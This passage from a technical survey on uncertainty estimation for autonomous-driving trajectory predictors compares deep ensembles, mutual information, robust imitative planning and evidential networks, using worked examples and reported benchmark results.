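| First (ideal order) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Last | 0 | −0.66 | 0.81 | −0.87 |

Ranking the errors perfectly gives a correlation of only 0.75 here, because the scores rise in even steps while the errors do not. A correlation of 0.42 in one paper and an AUROC of 0.75 in another could therefore come from equally good detectors.

For wrong maneuvers, Traub and colleagues derive an exact link between AUROC and the retention area. When removed predictions count as correct and a is the share of maneuvers the predictor gets right,

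area = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

Converting between AUROC and the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve requires the predictor's accuracy on the same test scenes. For example, an AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to an area of 0.006 if the predictor is right 95% of the time and 0.050 if it is right 75% of the time. No formula converts between them for trajectory errors, because the area then also depends on how large each error is.

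## Disagreement among several models

The small network's forecast for the tram in scene B depended on the starting value of its weight on length because training never changed that weight. A developer can expose this dependence by training several networks from different starting weights and running them all on the same scene. The networks should agree on forecasts that the training data determined, but may well disagree on others. Researchers call such a group of networks an ensemble and each network a member.

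### Where members agree and where they diverge

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the usual recipe, the deep ensemble. Every member has the same design and trains on all the data with a loss such as the NLL. Only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples differ. Five members is the suggested default. The combined prediction is a mixture in which every member has equal weight:

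p(y) = (p₁(y) + … + p_M(y)) / M

Members agree where training data are plentiful, because a member that forecasts thousands of similar scenes badly has a high loss, and training corrects it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach* that a rare scene adds little to the loss and a missing one adds nothing. Members can therefore fit the training data equally well and still give different forecasts for such a scene.

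How far the members diverge depends partly on how widely the developer spreads their starting weights. Suppose the starting weights on length come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 per metre. A member whose weight is one standard deviation from zero gives the tram a 93% or 7% chance of turning right, depending on the weight's sign. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the chance is 56% or 44%, so the members nearly agree even though none of them has trained on a tram. The starting weights act as a prior, the kind of assumption that Bengs and colleagues consider unavoidable.

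Training each member on different data can also make the members differ. For each member, bootstrapping draws N examples at random, with repeats, from a dataset of N, so the member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse.

Monte Carlo dropout can replace several separate networks with one, which reduces training and storage. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at every training step. Developers normally turn it off once training ends, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run each scene through the network several times, with different units off each time. Each run counts as a member of the ensemble, so the vehicle still has to do several runs per forecast. The share of units switched off affects how much the runs differ. If a developer picks that share without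 reference to the data, the amount of disagreement partly reflects that choice.

Disagreement supplements the standard deviation that each member outputs. In a test on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried networks that output only a forecast, and used the spread between the forecasts as the uncertainty. This worked less well than using networks that had learned a standard deviation. Combining several networks that had learned one helped most far from the training points.

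### Splitting the total entropy

For maneuver probabilities, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

total entropy = average member entropy + mutual information

Mutual information measures how far the members' predictions lie from their average:

mutual information = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) log(p_m(y) / p(y))

where m runs over the members and y over the maneuvers. It is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. The usual reading treats average member entropy as data uncertainty and mutual information as model uncertainty.

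Suppose an ensemble predicts motion in the three earlier scenes. At the T-junction in scene A, every member gives a right turn a probability of 50%. For the tram in scene B, half the members give a right turn 99% and the other half give it 1%. For the truck in scene C, which swings right before turning left, every member gives a right turn 99%.

| Scene | Averaged prediction (right/left) | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
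|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| C | 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Scenes A and B have identical averaged predictions but different mutual information. A vehicle could call a remote operator when mutual information is high and drive through ordinary junctions on its own. Total entropy might still be the better score for detecting wrong maneuvers, because it flags scene A as well as scene B.

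None of the scores in the table flags scene C. All the members learned about the same weight on lane position from the recorded cars, so they extend the same pattern to the truck and make the same mistake. Their weights on length may differ, but even if these were as far apart as those behind the forecasts in scene B, the members would give the right turn a probability between 93% and 99.9%, and mutual information would be only 0.02. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes failures in unfamiliar traffic as often like this, with plausible forecasts and no rise in the reported uncertainty.

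### From maneuvers to positions

The formula for maneuvers requires every member to use the same list of options. "Left turn" means the same thing in every member, but "mode 1" may not, because each network learns its modes in its own order. Suppose one member lists a left turn at 70% and then a right turn at 30%, while another lists the same two turns with the same probabilities in reverse order. They agree completely, but comparing them mode by mode gives a mutual information of 0.08. Two members that both give mode 1 a probability of 70% would have a mutual information of zero even if their first modes led to different roads.

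Li and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the road into a grid of small squares. Each of their seven networks outputs the probability that the vehicle will be in each square 3 seconds later. The squares are the same for every network, so the maneuver formula works almost unchanged.

Most predictors output mixtures of Gaussians, whose entropy has no exact formula. The method of Distelzweig and colleagues estimates both entropies from samples:

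1. For each member, obtain a density over the road user's final position. If the predictor outputs a mixture of Gaussians, use that. Otherwise, fit one to the end points of its predicted trajectories.
2. Draw the same number of positions from each member's density.
3. At each position, take minus the logarithm of the density given by the member that produced it. The average over all positions is the average member entropy.
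4. At the same positions, take minus the logarithm of the density averaged over all members. The average of these values is the total entropy.
5. Subtract the average member entropy from the total entropy to get the mutual information.

Suppose that, at the fork with branches 10 metres to either side, one member predicts only the left branch and another only the right, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A sample at the centre of the right branch has a density of 0.40 under its own member and 0.20 under the average of the two. The negative logarithms are 0.92 and 1.61, so the sample contributes their difference, 0.69, to the mutual information. Averaged over many samples, the total entropy is 2.11, the average member entropy is 1.42 and the mutual information is 0.69. If both members had predicted both branches with equal probability, the total entropy would still be 2.11, but the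 mutual information would be zero.

This estimate cannot exceed log M, which is 0.69 for two members and 1.10 for three, because the averaged density always includes the member's own density divided by M. Once the members' predictions no longer overlap, moving them further apart does not raise the estimate. Two members with standard deviations of 0.1 metres whose forecasts are 1 metre apart score about the same 0.69 as the two at the fork, whose forecasts are 20 metres apart. Li and colleagues consider this independence of scale an advantage for measuring how rare a scene is. For a planner it can also be a drawback, since a disagreement over 1 metre along a clear lane seldom matters.

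Chugh and Dorn measure disagreement by averaging each member's predicted positions and calculating the covariance of these averages around the overall mean. They then add this to the average covariance within the members. At the fork, the variance between the members would be 100 square metres, compared with 0.25 for the two forecasts 1 metre apart. But a covariance describes a distribution with several peaks poorly, so Distelzweig and colleagues chose entropy.

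Disagreement among members can also make the combined forecast worse. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) takes a weighted average of the trajectories from three existing predictors. When one predicted going straight and another a turn, the average sometimes followed a path between the two that no driver would take. The variance among the three was high in such cases, so a planner could still use it as a warning. The variance is less useful in the other kind of failure the paper describes, where one predictor is confidently wrong.

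### Tests on recorded traffic

In 2024, Distelzweig and colleagues tested their method on nuScenes with the predictors PGP, LAformer and LaPred. Each ensemble combined either three copies of one predictor or one copy of each. The table gives the correlation between each score and minADE over five trajectories.

| Predictor | Single network, entropy | Ensemble, total entropy | Ensemble, average member entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
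|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| LAformer | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| LaPred | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| One of each | – | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Every ensemble did better than the single networks of the same type, but disagreement contributed less to this than one might expect. With LAformer, averaging the members' entropies raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.38, and adding mutual information raised it only to 0.39. LaPred is the exception, since mutual information was the best of its three ensemble scores. The comparison with single networks is also not exact, because the scores were predicting different errors. The ensembles used a different method to choose their five trajectories and had smaller errors, with LAformer's minADE falling from 1.51 to 1.20 metres.

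Even the score with the best correlation, 0.39, explains only about 15% of the variance in error. If scores and errors both followed bell curves, the tenth of forecasts with the highest scores would contain about 26% of the tenth with the largest errors, compared with 10% for a random score. No score can explain some of the remaining variance, because it depends on what drivers happen to do. Measuring error with minADE probably also lowers the correlation. A predictor that lists both turns at a T-junction has high entropy but a low minADE, so the score is penalized for reporting real uncertainty.

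Deep ensembles beat dropout in all three of these comparisons, though only slightly for LAformer (0.39 against 0.37). In Chugh and Dorn's 2026 results on German motorways, the deep ensemble had no advantage in ranking errors, with a correlation between predicted uncertainty and ADE of 0.33, against 0.34 for dropout. Its forecasts were more accurate, with an ADE of 0.44 metres, compared with 0.54 for dropout and 0.56 for the original single network. An engineer might therefore choose a deep ensemble for its accuracy, but these figures give little reason to choose one for detecting failures.

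### Corrupted and unfamiliar scenes

To see whether the scores rise in abnormal scenes, Distelzweig and colleagues corrupted the nuScenes data in four ways:

- reversing the target vehicle's past track
- shuffling the points of that track at random
- setting half the past track to zero for the target and all surrounding vehicles
- deleting three quarters of the lanes at random

For the ensemble with one of each predictor, the median mutual information was above the upper quartile for normal scenes under three of the corruptions, but only above the normal median when the tracks were zeroed. The median of the average member entropy was also higher than normal under every corruption, although this entropy is usually taken to measure only data uncertainty. Some of the rise could be a real increase in data uncertainty, because a predictor that has lost most of the lanes has less information about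 where a car may go.

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that mutual information identifies the corrupted scenes best, but they report only medians and quartiles, not an AUROC. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, and the corrupted scenes' median were exactly at the normal scenes' upper quartile, the AUROC would be 0.68. An alarm threshold at that quartile would catch at least half the corrupted scenes and flag a quarter of the normal ones. With one corrupted scene per 1,000 normal ones, that means 250 false alarms for each corrupted scene, whether or not the detector catches it. The medians don't show whether a higher threshold would do much better or much worse.

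Results on these corruptions are a limited guide to performance on the road. Simple software could detect zeroed tracks or randomly jumping positions without running a predictor. Total entropy also correlated less strongly with minADE under most of the corruptions, which made the scores less useful for ranking errors.

In their 2024 study, Li and colleagues used real changes of location, training on drone recordings from 12 sites and testing partly on recordings from new sites, including motorway exits, a road layout missing from training. Some of their cases closely resemble scenes A and B. In one, the members agreed that a car might go either of two ways, because the drone recordings did not show its indicators. In another, the members disagreed about a car that had stopped in the right-hand lane while the cars ahead of and behind it kept moving.

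Most cases at the new sites nevertheless had low mutual information. This may be appropriate, because most forecasts there were good. One network, allowed six guesses at the final position, missed in 6.9% of cases at the new sites and 2.0% at the familiar ones. The dataset's organisers keep the test answers private, so Li and colleagues could not check whether the cases with high disagreement were the ones the network missed.

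The high scores came mostly from cars approaching an exit at high speed. At the new sites, the correlation between speed and mutual information was 0.71, compared with 0.25 to 0.29 in the familiar groups. Fast cars were scarce in the training data, so the result is consistent with the idea that disagreement tracks a lack of data. However, a simple speed threshold might have found many of the same cases.

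Li and colleagues also describe a merge where some networks' forecasts followed the neighbouring cars off the road and others followed the lane. They regard this disagreement as a fault because the driving was normal and the scene should not have counted as rare. For a failure detector, the disagreement would have been a correct warning, since some of the forecasts were wrong.

### Robust Imitative Planning

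An ensemble can also plan the vehicle's own path. In Robust Imitative Planning, which Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, introduced, each member learns from recorded expert driving and outputs a density q_k(y) for any plan y. A high density means that an expert would be likely to drive that way in the current scene. The uncertainty score is the variance of the log-likelihood across the members:

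u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y)]

The planner then searches for the plan y that maximises the smallest log q_k(y) across the members, plus a term for reaching the destination. A less pessimistic version maximises the average over the members instead. Some invented log-likelihoods show the difference.

| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the obstacle | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 | 14.2 |
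| Slow down | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Passing has the highest average score because two members score it highly. The pessimistic rule selects slowing down because, although only member 3 ranks it first, no member gives it a very low likelihood.

Filos and colleagues trained their networks in one town of the CARLA driving simulator and tested them on roads the town did not have. The table gives the share of drives that reached the destination without an infraction, out of 70, 40 and 50 drives, respectively.

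| Planning rule | Turns at unusual angles | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Most optimistic member | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Average of members | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Most pessimistic member | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The gain on roundabouts is large compared with the standard errors of 6 to 10 points, but the gain on turns is not. Even the best rule failed on most roundabouts. An adaptive version passes control to an expert driver when the variance exceeds a threshold, then learns from the driver's actions. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but Filos and colleagues warn that learning this way can make the network forget what it had already learned.

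They also tested the variance as a crash warning by recording each method's score 4 seconds before impact in 50 crashes per method. They report that the variance was a useful detector but a single network's NLL for its own plan was not. Because the test starts from crashes, it measures missed failures better than false alarms.

When Distelzweig and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of other vehicles, it correlated only weakly with minADE on the original nuScenes data, at 0.04 to 0.17, compared with 0.21 to 0.28 for mutual information from the same ensembles. On corrupted scenes, mutual information had the higher correlation in 41 of 42 combinations of ensemble and corruption. They attribute the score's weaker results to the variance being a heuristic.

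A likely weakness of the variance of the log-likelihood is its sensitivity to unlikely events. For a right turn, this score is 0 in scenes A and C and 5.3 in scene B, so it distinguishes scene B from the other two, as mutual information does. But if one member assigns a maneuver a probability of one in a thousand and another assigns it one in a million, the score is 11.9, more than twice its value in scene B, although both probabilities are close to zero. The mutual information in this case is 0.0003. The weakness matters less when a planner scores only serious candidate plans, as Filos and colleagues intended.

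### Whether mutual information measures ignorance

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) dispute the usual reading of the entropy split. They argue that mutual information measures conflict between ensemble members more than ignorance. If an ensemble had no information about the direction of a turn, one might expect its members' probabilities for a right turn to be spread evenly from 0 to 1. Mutual information would then be 0.19, only 28% of its maximum of 0.69. It reaches the maximum when half the members give a right turn a probability of 1 and the other half give it a probability of 0. This is a stranger state of knowledge, because it implies that the direction is already determined but unknown.

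The members in scene B were close to that extreme. Suppose instead that five members put the tram's chance of turning right at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The total entropy is still 0.69, but the average member entropy is 0.51 and the mutual information is 0.18. Under the usual reading, most of the uncertainty comes from the tram's unpredictability, even though its rails allow only one turn.

Wimmer and colleagues also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of data uncertainty and model uncertainty. Before any training, an ideal measure would put both total and model uncertainty at their maximum. If the two have the same maximum, subtracting one from the other gives zero data uncertainty, even for a fair coin toss. The average entropy of the members' predictions is also only an estimate of data uncertainty, made by networks that may have learned too little about such scenes.

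Their experiments with image classifiers support this. In three of four cases, average member entropy started high and fell as the training set grew, although the images were no less ambiguous. They also trained a deep ensemble of ten networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and tested it on irregular polygons. Both parts of the entropy rose, as they did in the corrupted traffic scenes.

These objections cast more doubt on the sizes of the two parts than on the order in which they rank scenes. The tram with five scattered forecasts still has a mutual information of 0.18, compared with zero for the ordinary T-junction, so a detector with a low enough threshold could separate them. However, the larger average member entropy does not show that the tram's behaviour is mainly random or that more data would not help.

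### Shared mistakes and cost

Members trained on the same data tend to lack the same examples, so adding more members of the same kind would not help with the truck in scene C. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example from a system that plans its own vehicle's path in simulation. Disagreement among its trajectories rose before one collision, but the system failed to anticipate some other dangerous situations, possibly because its training covered them one-sidedly. Its trajectories also diverged when the forecast extended past the end of the vehicle's directions, and this kind of divergence is little evidence of danger.

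Mixing different designs is one way to reduce shared mistakes. In every comparison on corrupted scenes, the ensemble with one each of PGP, LAformer and LaPred had a smaller rise in error than the single networks, and its total entropy followed the errors more closely. On normal scenes it was no better than three copies of LAformer. Different designs may well respond differently to corrupted input, but they all learned from the same recordings. If none of those recordings contains a tram, the training does not ensure that the networks will disagree about trams.

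The more immediate obstacle is that five networks need about five times the computation and memory of one, and a vehicle has to update its forecasts several times a second. Distelzweig and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too much for real-time use and suggest distillation, which trains one small network to imitate the ensemble. The small network has to learn the members' separate predictions, because their average is the same 50/50 in scenes A and B. It also has to reproduce their disagreement in scenes unlike those it trained on, which its training loss does not guarantee.

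They also suggest building the ensemble from several versions of the last layer on top of one shared network, which takes little more computation than a single predictor. Every member then receives only the information that the shared layers keep. If those layers discard a vehicle's length, an unusual length, such as 30 metres, cannot make the members' predictions disagree.

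## Networks that output their amount of evidence

An ensemble needs several networks because each one outputs only probabilities, which don't indicate how much training data supports them. Evidential networks are meant to indicate this in a single run. They output an amount of evidence for each maneuver, and the probabilities are calculated from those amounts.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, set out a widely used version. For K maneuvers, the network outputs K amounts of evidence, none of them negative. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters α₁ to α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. It covers every way of dividing 100% among the maneuvers, and its density at a vector p is proportional to

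p₁^(α₁−1) × … × p_K^(α_K−1)

With S as the sum of the parameters, the predicted probabilities and the uncertainty u are

p_k = α_k / S and u = K / S

Two outputs for four maneuvers show the difference from ordinary probabilities.

| Parameters | Probability of each maneuver | Standard deviation of that probability | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 25% | 19 points | 1 |
| (100, 100, 100, 100) | 25% | 2 points | 0.01 |

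The parameters work like counts. The second row is what an observer would believe after seeing each maneuver 99 times in the same situation, and the first row is what they would believe before seeing any. Ideally, the network would output a lot of evidence for scene A and none for scene B.

Evidence also keeps some information that softmax discards. In the U-turn example, softmax gave the same probabilities for two very different sets of raw scores. Sensoy and colleagues set negative raw scores to zero and use the rest as evidence. The first set was all negative, so it contains no evidence and u is 1. The second set (7, 9, 7 and 6) contains 29 units of evidence, so u is 4/33, or 0.12. Whether a U-turn produces low raw scores depends on training.

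### How the loss sets the evidence

The loss of Sensoy and colleagues averages the squared error over the Dirichlet distribution. With y_k equal to 1 for the maneuver that took place and 0 for the others, it is

loss = Σ (y_k − p_k)² + Σ p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1)

The second sum shrinks as evidence grows, even if the forecast gets no better. If a car turns left, the loss is 0.90 for the first output in the table and 0.75 for the second, although both assigned the left turn a probability of 25%.

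A penalty counteracts this. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the Dirichlet distribution is from the flat one after the evidence for the maneuver that took place is removed. If a car turns left, ten units of evidence for stopping would add a penalty of 3.1, whereas ten units for turning left would add nothing. The penalty's weight, λ, rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, because a strong penalty from the start could make the network output zero evidence in scenes it would otherwise have learned to predict.

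Every T-junction forecast includes some evidence for a turn that the car did not make, so the penalty applies there however much data the network has. For a network with only two options and an even split, the loss is lowest at 0.12 units of evidence per turn when λ is 1, which gives u = 0.89, and at 24 units per turn when λ is 0.01, which gives u = 0.04. On a road where every car goes straight, the best forecast has no wrong evidence and u can fall towards zero. In familiar scenes, this u therefore largely reflects how varied the outcomes are, and with λ at 1 it would flag an ordinary junction much as entropy does.

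*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that a network can also get stuck at zero evidence, because the gradient vanishes for training examples where it outputs none. The network then stops learning from the examples where learning is most needed, so u may stay high even for scenes in the training data.

### Evidence from the density of training scenes

The loss applies only to training scenes, so it leaves the evidence for a tram undetermined. A design from 2020 called the Posterior Network deals with this by calculating evidence from how densely the training scenes lie around the new one:

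α_c = 1 + N_c × r(z | c)

Here z is a short list of numbers that the network computes from the scene, N_c is a count assigned to maneuver c, and r is the density of z among training scenes that ended in c. A density must integrate to 1, so one that is high around familiar scenes must be low almost everywhere else, where α_c falls back to 1.

This could flag the truck in scene C, which no ensemble score did. Suppose 5,000 recorded cars turned left and 5,000 turned right, and each group's positions in the lane followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, centred 9 centimetres from the middle on the side they turned towards. A car in the middle gets about 6,400 units of evidence for each turn. The truck, 2.3 metres to the right of the middle, gets practically none, so u is 1 and the forecast chance of a right turn changes from 99% to 50%.

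The tram in scene B is in the centre of its lane, so if z contains only lane position, the tram gets the same 6,400 units of evidence as a car. It would get low evidence only if z also included its length. The amounts also aren't true counts, because measuring position in centimetres instead of metres would divide every density by 100, leaving 64 units instead of 6,400.

### Separate evidence for behaviour, road and surroundings

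*Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Itkina and Kochenderfer, 2022) applies this design to CoverNet, a predictor that chooses among a fixed set of trajectories, 64 in this case. The network computes four numbers each for the road user's past behaviour, the road layout and the surrounding traffic. Each group of four produces its own Dirichlet distribution over the 64 trajectories, and the forecast uses the average of the three distributions' parameters. If one distribution has low evidence, an engineer can tell which of the three factors is unfamiliar.

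Extra networks reconstruct the past track, the map and the neighbours' tracks, and are meant to make each list represent its own subject. However, they reconstruct the map and the neighbours' tracks from an earlier layer with 4,096 numbers, so this training doesn't ensure that the final four numbers retain the road layout.

They tested the network on nuScenes with two kinds of shift. In the first, the training data contained only road users that had moved less than 10 metres in the past second, and the shifted scenes contained faster ones. In the second, the training data came from two Singapore neighbourhoods without roundabouts or big streets, and the shifted scenes came from Boston drives that included a roundabout. The shifts raised the average error of ordinary CoverNet's top trajectory from 4.3 to 7.1 metres in the first test and from 4.7 to 6.1 metres in the second. The table gives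 the AUROC for telling shifted scenes from familiar ones.

| Score | Faster road users | Boston roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CoverNet, largest probability | 0.241 | 0.690 |
| Ensemble of 5, variance between members | 0.693 | 0.552 |
| Ensemble of 10, variance between members | 0.913 | 0.553 |
| Evidence from a single list | 0.919 | 0.756 |
| Evidence from three lists, averaged | 0.955 | 0.838 |

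The evidential scores were the best in both tests, but the table somewhat overstates their advantage. On the Boston scenes, the largest averaged probability of the five-member ensemble reached 0.786, much closer to 0.838 than the variance was. In the first test, distance travelled defined the shift and was available to the network, so a simple threshold on it would have scored 1. In the second, drivers keep to the left in Singapore and to the right in Boston, which may have helped the detector as much as the roundabouts did.

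Evidence was less useful for finding wrong forecasts, meaning those where the top-ranked trajectory was not the closest of the 64. On familiar scenes in the speed test, the largest Dirichlet parameter had an AUROC of 0.621, compared with 0.652 for the same network's largest probability and 0.638 for ordinary CoverNet's. On the shifted scenes, ordinary CoverNet's AUROC was 0.430. The evidential network reached 0.733 with its largest probability alone, and only slightly more, 0.745, with its largest Dirichlet parameter.

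The separate amounts often behaved as intended. Evidence for past behaviour fell as speed rose beyond the range in the training data, and evidence for the road was much lower at an example roundabout than on a straight road. In one scene with a fast car in heavy traffic, evidence for past behaviour was close to its minimum while evidence for the surroundings stayed high, presumably because heavy traffic was common in the slow training scenes. Averaging the three totals can hide a low one. If one is at its minimum of 64 and the other two are 1,000, the average is 688, so it is better to check each total separately.

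This network was slow to run because it had to evaluate 192 densities, one for each trajectory in each list. It made 0.80 forecasts a second on the researchers' hardware, compared with 0.92 for the ensemble of five, 0.46 for the ensemble of ten and 4.6 for ordinary CoverNet. The version with one list made 1.8. The three-list network was also slightly less accurate than ordinary CoverNet. Its top-trajectory errors on familiar scenes were 4.7 and 4.8 metres in the two tests.

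### Evidence for positions

Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, extended evidence to positions. Their predictor builds on an existing network called HiVT and gives each mode a Dirichlet parameter, trained with the loss of Sensoy and colleagues. For each coordinate at each time step, it outputs four numbers, m, n, a and b, which define a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. This is a distribution over the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) introduced its use as a network output. The forecast is m, and the uncertainty has two parts:

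data variance = b / (a − 1)

model variance = b / ((a − 1) × n)

The number n acts as a count of observations, because the average of n observations has a variance n times smaller than that of a single observation. The main term in the loss is the NLL of the recorded position, averaged over all the Gaussians. This NLL depends on n and b only through b(1 + n)/n, so very different outputs can fit equally well. The table shows two such outputs with the same m and with a = 2.

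| n | b | Data variance | Model variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 m² | 2.00 m² | 4 m² |
| 100 | 3.96 | 3.96 m² | 0.04 m² | 4 m² |

Both rows have the same NLL wherever the road user ends up, although model uncertainty makes up half the variance in the upper row and only 1% in the lower one. The loss therefore needs a penalty to distinguish them. Marvi and colleagues use the absolute error multiplied by 2n + a, plus a KL term that pulls the output towards zero evidence. If the forecast is off by 2 metres, the first penalty is 8 for the upper row and 404 for the lower one. On its own, this penalty would always favour the lower n, however many examples the network had trained on. It has little effect where the forecast is nearly exact, and the survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) notes that large amounts of evidence are then not penalised.

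Marvi and colleagues compute one score per road user by adding the data and model variances, averaging the sum over time steps and modes, and multiplying the result by u for the mode probabilities. Both outputs in the table therefore contribute the same 4 square metres, so a test of this score cannot show whether the variance is split correctly between data and model. The score also omits the distance between modes. At the fork with branches 10 metres to either side, it would include the variance of 1 square metre within each branch but not the 100 square metres between branches, except to the extent that u reflects the choice of branch.

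They tested it on the Argoverse 1 and 2 datasets, using retention curves. The first two columns below are their results on Argoverse 2. The last column divides the area under the retention curve by half of minADE, which is the area expected if predictions are removed in random order and each removed prediction counts as zero error.

| Method | minADE (m) | Retention area (m) | Share of random area |
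|---|---|---|---|
| Original HiVT | 1.06 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.06 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Evidence for positions | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Evidence for positions and modes | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.77 |

The evidential versions have the smallest areas because their forecasts are more accurate. Relative to their own errors, they rank forecasts no better than the ensemble does, and the original HiVT's output spread gives the best ranking. With the weighted ADE, the shares are 0.78 for HiVT, 0.74 for the ensemble, and 0.76 and 0.78 for the two evidential versions. On Argoverse 1, the ensemble is again slightly better than both evidential versions.

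Speed and calibration are better reasons to use this predictor. It makes a forecast in 5.6 milliseconds, almost nine times faster than the methods that need several runs. Adding evidence for the modes reduced the calibration error of their probabilities on Argoverse 1 from 0.05 to less than 0.01, though it raised the weighted ADE from 1.88 to 1.94 metres.

The scenes with high uncertainty were often different from those with high error. Examples with high uncertainty included a pedestrian close to a car and several vehicles moving jerkily. The example with high error mostly showed fast cars going straight, for which small errors in predicted speed add up over distance.

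Another experiment bears more directly on lack of knowledge because it tested whether more data helped. Marvi and colleagues trained on half of Argoverse 2 and then added another quarter of the dataset. Adding the most uncertain scenes reduced minADE to 0.81 metres, compared with 0.85 for randomly chosen scenes and 0.83 for ordinary training on the full dataset. The score was therefore useful for choosing training scenes, but choosing those with the largest actual errors also gave 0.81, which suggests that a score for difficulty might have worked as well as one for lack of knowledge.

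### Whether the evidence measures ignorance

Bengs and colleagues showed that no loss on single outcomes can reward an accurate report of model uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a large family of evidential losses rewards instead. The family includes the loss of the Posterior Network, which Itkina and Kochenderfer adapted. If p_k is the true probability of maneuver k and the penalty has weight λ, the best output is

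α_k = 1 + p_k / λ

The evidence adds up to 1/λ in every familiar scene. With λ at 0.01 and four maneuvers, a T-junction where traffic splits evenly between two maneuvers gets Dirichlet parameters of (1, 51, 51, 1), and a road where everyone goes straight gets (101, 1, 1, 1). Both have u = 4/104, whether the training data contain a thousand such scenes or a million. When Shen and colleagues trained image classifiers on increasing amounts of data, accuracy rose but model uncertainty hardly changed.

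Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential outputs with a direct measure of how much a prediction depends on the training data. They drew 100 training sets from a known distribution, trained an ordinary network on each, and used the variation among the 100 predictions as the reference. An evidential network trained without a penalty gave almost no uncertainty for any input. With a penalty, its uncertainty was larger but still far from the reference, especially where there were no training data. They tried other penalty weights, but these did not fix the mismatch. They describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples as a whole.

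Users of these methods have largely accepted the objection and defend a weaker claim. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), on how people click on ranked search results, treats evidential uncertainty as a heuristic that can be a useful proxy in practice. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only that they get less evidence than familiar ones, so the amounts need not mean anything. Shen and colleagues agree that the methods can detect shifted data efficiently, but on images they found no clear advantage from calculating evidence from densities. That calculation can work poorly even with a moderate number of features, though Itkina and Kochenderfer used only four per list.

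Their driving results fit this weaker claim. The networks assigned less evidence to shifted scenes than to familiar ones, but neither driving study tested whether evidence grows with the amount of training data. Itkina and Kochenderfer also chose the total count behind their evidence, and a penalty weight of 0.00001, because those settings worked well. A threshold chosen for one version of such a predictor would need rechecking after any change to either setting.

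The weaker claim may also fail for evidence about positions, where no density forces the evidence to fall in unfamiliar scenes. *ELLIPSE* (2026) uses a two-coordinate version of the same approach to plan a robot's own path from laser scans. It warns that the uncertainty may track the errors seen in training and fail to rise on unfamiliar inputs, even when the forecast is badly wrong.

Li, Chen and Yue (2025), in *Vicinal Label Supervision for Reliable Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation*, place part of the blame on the labels, arguing that treating each recorded label as certain hides both kinds of uncertainty. Shen and colleagues instead train several networks, each on a different subset of the data, then distil their separate predictions into a single evidential network. On images, networks trained this way detected unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers better than the other evidential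 methods, and their model uncertainty fell as the amount of training data grew.

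## Signals from features, gradients and learned error

A Posterior Network converts the density of training scenes into evidence, which requires a special output and loss. A developer can instead leave a trained predictor unchanged and use the density as a separate failure signal. Other detectors learn to estimate the forecast's error, or check how well the network can forecast movements that the vehicle has already observed. These detectors need only one predictor, and most of them use information that the predicted distribution leaves out.

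### Density of the encoder's features

Many predictors consist of an encoder, which turns a scene into a list of numbers called features, and a decoder, which turns the features into a forecast. Wiederer and colleagues use the encoder of HiVT, which outputs 128 features for each road user, based on its past movement and on the traffic and lanes within 50 metres. After training the predictor, they freeze it and fit a mixture of six Gaussians to the features of the training scenes. A new scene with features h gets the score

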